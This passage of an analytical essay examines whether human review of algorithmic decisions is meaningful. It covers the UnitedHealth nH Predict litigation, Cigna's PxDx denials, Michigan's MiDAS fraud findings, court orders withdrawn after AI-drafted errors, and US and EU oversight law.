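The estate of 91-year-old Gene Lokken leads the lawsuit. According to Payerchin's account of the complaint, he broke his leg and ankle in 2022, lost several appeals after UnitedHealth stopped paying, and spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month on care until he died almost a year later. Another patient's wife won her appeal, but the company stopped paying again after 40 days.

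### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made or influenced denials. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. The question in those claims is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the tool's accuracy is not directly at issue.

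The plaintiffs base their theory of damages on the same promise. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review they didn't get. UnitedHealth denies the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians involved (*Order*, 2026). These records could show, before any trial, whether the reported 1% target affected anyone's pay or job. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the tool's purpose and on the company's internal AI review board, but not the source code.

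In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed since 1 September, when the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

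### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's policies don't cover. A company doctor then signs the denials. ProPublica, which obtained internal records with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

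At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If reading a patient's file takes five minutes, the doctor with 60,000 denials would have needed 5,000 hours that month, which is full-time work for about 31 people. The doctors could not have checked these claims individually.

Cigna told The Hospitalist that it uses technology to verify coding, and it doesn't describe this as a review of each patient's medical needs. The company has also said that the system covers common, low-cost procedures and involves no AI. It says the system doesn't prevent anyone from getting care because it runs after treatment, but patients can still face a bill.

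If Cigna's coding rules are right and the codes are accurate, a doctor who read each file might reach the same decisions. The leaked records show how long the doctors spent, but not whether the denials were correct. ProPublica reported that a House committee chair cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorisations and asked what it would mean if Cigna's commercial claims were similar. But that rate again comes from appeals, and it concerns a different kind of decision.

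Members sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that state rules entitled them to a thorough, fair and objective review. In its *Minute Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave Cigna until 23 December 2026 to oppose the members' request to bring a class action.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Unlike the insurers' systems, Michigan's unemployment-fraud software has official error rates. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply in time. They then had to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

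The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. It found that 93% of an early batch of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. It completed the full review of 62,784 findings in 2017.

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

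The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with human involvement, but the difference may come from which cases staff handled, because the agency didn't assign them at random. People who never saw the questionnaire were more likely to get an automated finding, and many of them had probably done nothing wrong. If 15% of the people in the automated group and 56% of those in the group that staff handled had committed fraud, the error rates would have been exactly these even if staff had approved every accusation.

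Human involvement could also have been more useful than the table suggests. The figures cover only findings of fraud, so they leave out any fraud the agency missed and any suspicions that staff investigated and dropped. To measure the value of human review, the agency would have had to send a random share of the same flags to its staff.

The 44% is still damning, because it means nearly 10,000 people received a wrongful fraud finding from a process that involved an employee. "Some human involvement" could mean a full investigation or a single step in handling the file, and the label doesn't show whether anyone had the evidence or authority to reject the accusation. In 2022 Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants.

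### Two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

The final reviewer of AI-written text can be a judge with no quota to meet. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

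Both judges explained the mistakes in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both judges said the drafts had been posted to the public docket before the usual checks, including checks of the citations. The people who should have caught the errors didn't carry out the review, and nothing in the filing process stopped an unchecked draft, so these cases are poor evidence that judges read AI text and believe it.

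In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) credits Neals with detecting the errors himself, but lawyers had written to him to point them out. The state's lawyers also raised the problem in Mississippi. In both cases, the most effective check came from people outside the court who had read the documents and had a reason to object. A patient with a broken leg is much less able to check the documents behind a denied claim and object to them.

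Wingate has since required a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites. Neals introduced a written AI policy. The printing rule seems more useful, because a missing printout is easy to notice, while a policy can be ignored, as the earlier ban was.

### How an institution can make a reviewer a formality

Psychologists usually attribute poor human review to people's tendency to trust machines. In the insurance cases, the reported targets and review speeds would be enough to cause poor review even if the reviewers had no such tendency.

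Take a physician with no automation bias who reviews proposed denials. Her employer regards a wrongful denial and an unnecessary approval as equally bad, but it notices every unnecessary approval and learns of a wrongful denial only if the patient appeals and wins. If p is the probability that the denial is wrong, and 12% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win, she gets into less trouble by signing the denial whenever

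0.12·p < 1 − p

This holds until p reaches 89%. A physician who is 80% sure that a patient needs more care would still be safer denying it. If only 0.2% of patients appealed, she would be safer denying it unless she were at least 99.8% sure. These numbers apply to an employer that uses every error it sees against her. Most employers are less harsh, but weaker pressure of the same kind would still push her towards denial.

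Overriding a system can also take more work than agreeing with it. A reviewer who agrees with a proposed denial clicks once, while one who disagrees may have to read the file, telephone a nursing home and defend her decision to a manager. If her employer allows only a few seconds per case, she can't do any of that. She will then correct almost none of the system's errors, so her review can barely improve on the system alone.

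Training the reviewer about automation bias won't help, since she may already know the recommendation is wrong. A better explanation of the model's output won't help either, because she has no time to read it. Claims adjusters' complaints about employers tracking their use of AI suggest that some of these pressures exist outside health insurance, but don't show how common the pressures are.

As with the bail judges, an override rate alone is not enough to detect the problem. Comparing reviewers' decisions before and after their employer introduced a target would be more informative. This is one reason the personnel records in the Lokken case matter.

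### American rules on health-insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. An AI tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect the tool.

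A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds without opening any files would clearly not comply with the law. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, and it doesn't restrict targets. Its deadlines for decisions protect patients from delay but also give an understaffed department a reason to hurry. State insurance law mostly doesn't apply to self-funded employer health plans, so many workers don't benefit from these rules.

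Other states have since worded their laws differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial.

A ban on AI as the "sole basis" is easy to satisfy, because almost any human step counts as another basis. The Texas rule is much stricter as written, but it could be hard to enforce. If a physician sees a model's prediction of 17 days and then denies care on day 18, an inspector can't easily tell whether the prediction was part of the reason.

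Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' recommendations. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the case. Guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use a length of stay predicted by a tool like nH Predict to assist their decisions, but they can't end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

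These rules cover in some detail what information the reviewer must consider, but barely address how much time she has or what targets her employer sets. Other federal rules prohibit paying physicians to withhold necessary care from a particular patient, but it isn't clear that they would prevent a target for average stays across thousands of patients. The Senate subcommittee recognized part of this gap. It recommended audits when denial rates rise sharply and regulations to limit how far predictive tools influence human reviewers, according to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*.

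Another Medicare programme, a pilot that began in six states in January 2026, uses technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. A licensed clinician must make any decision to reject a request, but the company still has an incentive to reject requests because it earns a share of the money that rejections save. The programme also scores the companies on quality, which may offset some of that incentive.

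### The EU AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

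The words "authority" and "support" address the institutional problem more directly than anything in SB 1120. A regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case lacks support, and that one who risks dismissal for disagreeing lacks authority. But the Act doesn't specify caseloads or forbid targets, so the argument would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the two words. The Act's explicit mention of automation bias may even encourage companies to offer training to reviewers who instead need fewer cases.

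These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter here. Those include tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and decisions about public benefits, so a European version of MiDAS would probably count as high-risk. For insurance, the high-risk list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so it doesn't seem to include a model that values the cyclist's injury claim.

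The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is broader and already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

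Organisations could once avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's answer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

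Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much influence the score has, so an employee's signature isn't enough to avoid it. A European insurer that ran a system like PxDx at the reported speed would struggle to show that its doctors made the decisions. The test is harder to apply when a reviewer reads every file and still agrees with the model 95% of the time, unless the insurer has a record of what she decided before seeing the model's answer.

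European regulators say in their guidance on Article 22 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, finding that Uber's human checks before deactivating drivers for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic. Neither the guidance nor the ruling sets a minimum review time or controls how employers reward reviewers. Gultekin-Várkonyi warns that the oversight these laws guarantee may remain a formality unless people can meaningfully examine the AI's output.

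| Rule | What the person must do | Time | Information | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Decide whether care is medically necessary | Deadlines, but no minimum | Patient's history and doctor's recommendation | Not addressed |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Review a denial before the insurer issues it | Deadlines, but no minimum | Individual circumstances, with reassessment before ending a stay | Barely addressed |
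| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system and be able to reverse its output | Only through "support" | The system's abilities and limits | Only through "authority" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence, or intervene when someone contests a decision | Not addressed | All relevant data, under the guidance | Only through authority to change the decision |

### Should the law require human review?

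Human review can bring in facts that the system doesn't have. A nurse who telephones the facility may learn that the patient lives alone and can't climb her stairs. Review also limits how fast software can repeat a mistake, which MiDAS did thousands of times over nearly two years. People can also enforce a commitment to human review. The Lokken plaintiffs are still in court only because UnitedHealth promised that clinicians would decide, and a legal duty would give the same protection to patients whose insurers made no such promise.

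*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument against relying on rules that require human review. It examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. The fairness survey by Chen and colleagues supports part of this, since the public rated algorithmic decisions as fair as human ones even when the human review was minimal. Green would require agencies to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

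Review can also make decisions less accurate. Most bail judges in one American city did worse than the risk score they were overriding. That evidence is a weaker argument against the health-insurance laws, because they require human review only for denials. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a denial costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive a patient of care. If a lawmaker thinks a wrongful denial is much worse than an unnecessary payment, reviewing only denials can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy.

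The more serious objection is that a signature takes little effort to supply and is difficult to evaluate, so an insurer can comply with most of these rules and still correct very few errors. Insurers also get no credit under the rules for better checks that don't involve a person, such as a second model that searches the whole file for reasons to pay.

Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it wouldn't be very hard to meet for denials. A regulator could take 400 denials at random each year and have independent clinicians decide them from the full file, without seeing the model's output or the insurer's decision. That would estimate the share of denials the clinicians disagreed with to within about five percentage points, an estimate that even millions of appeals can't provide. If the regulator also recorded how long the insurer's reviewers spent on each case and any targets they worked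 under, it could check whether the insurers with the fastest reviews or the strictest targets also made the most mistakes. Fines based on the results would make wrongful denials expensive even when patients don't appeal.
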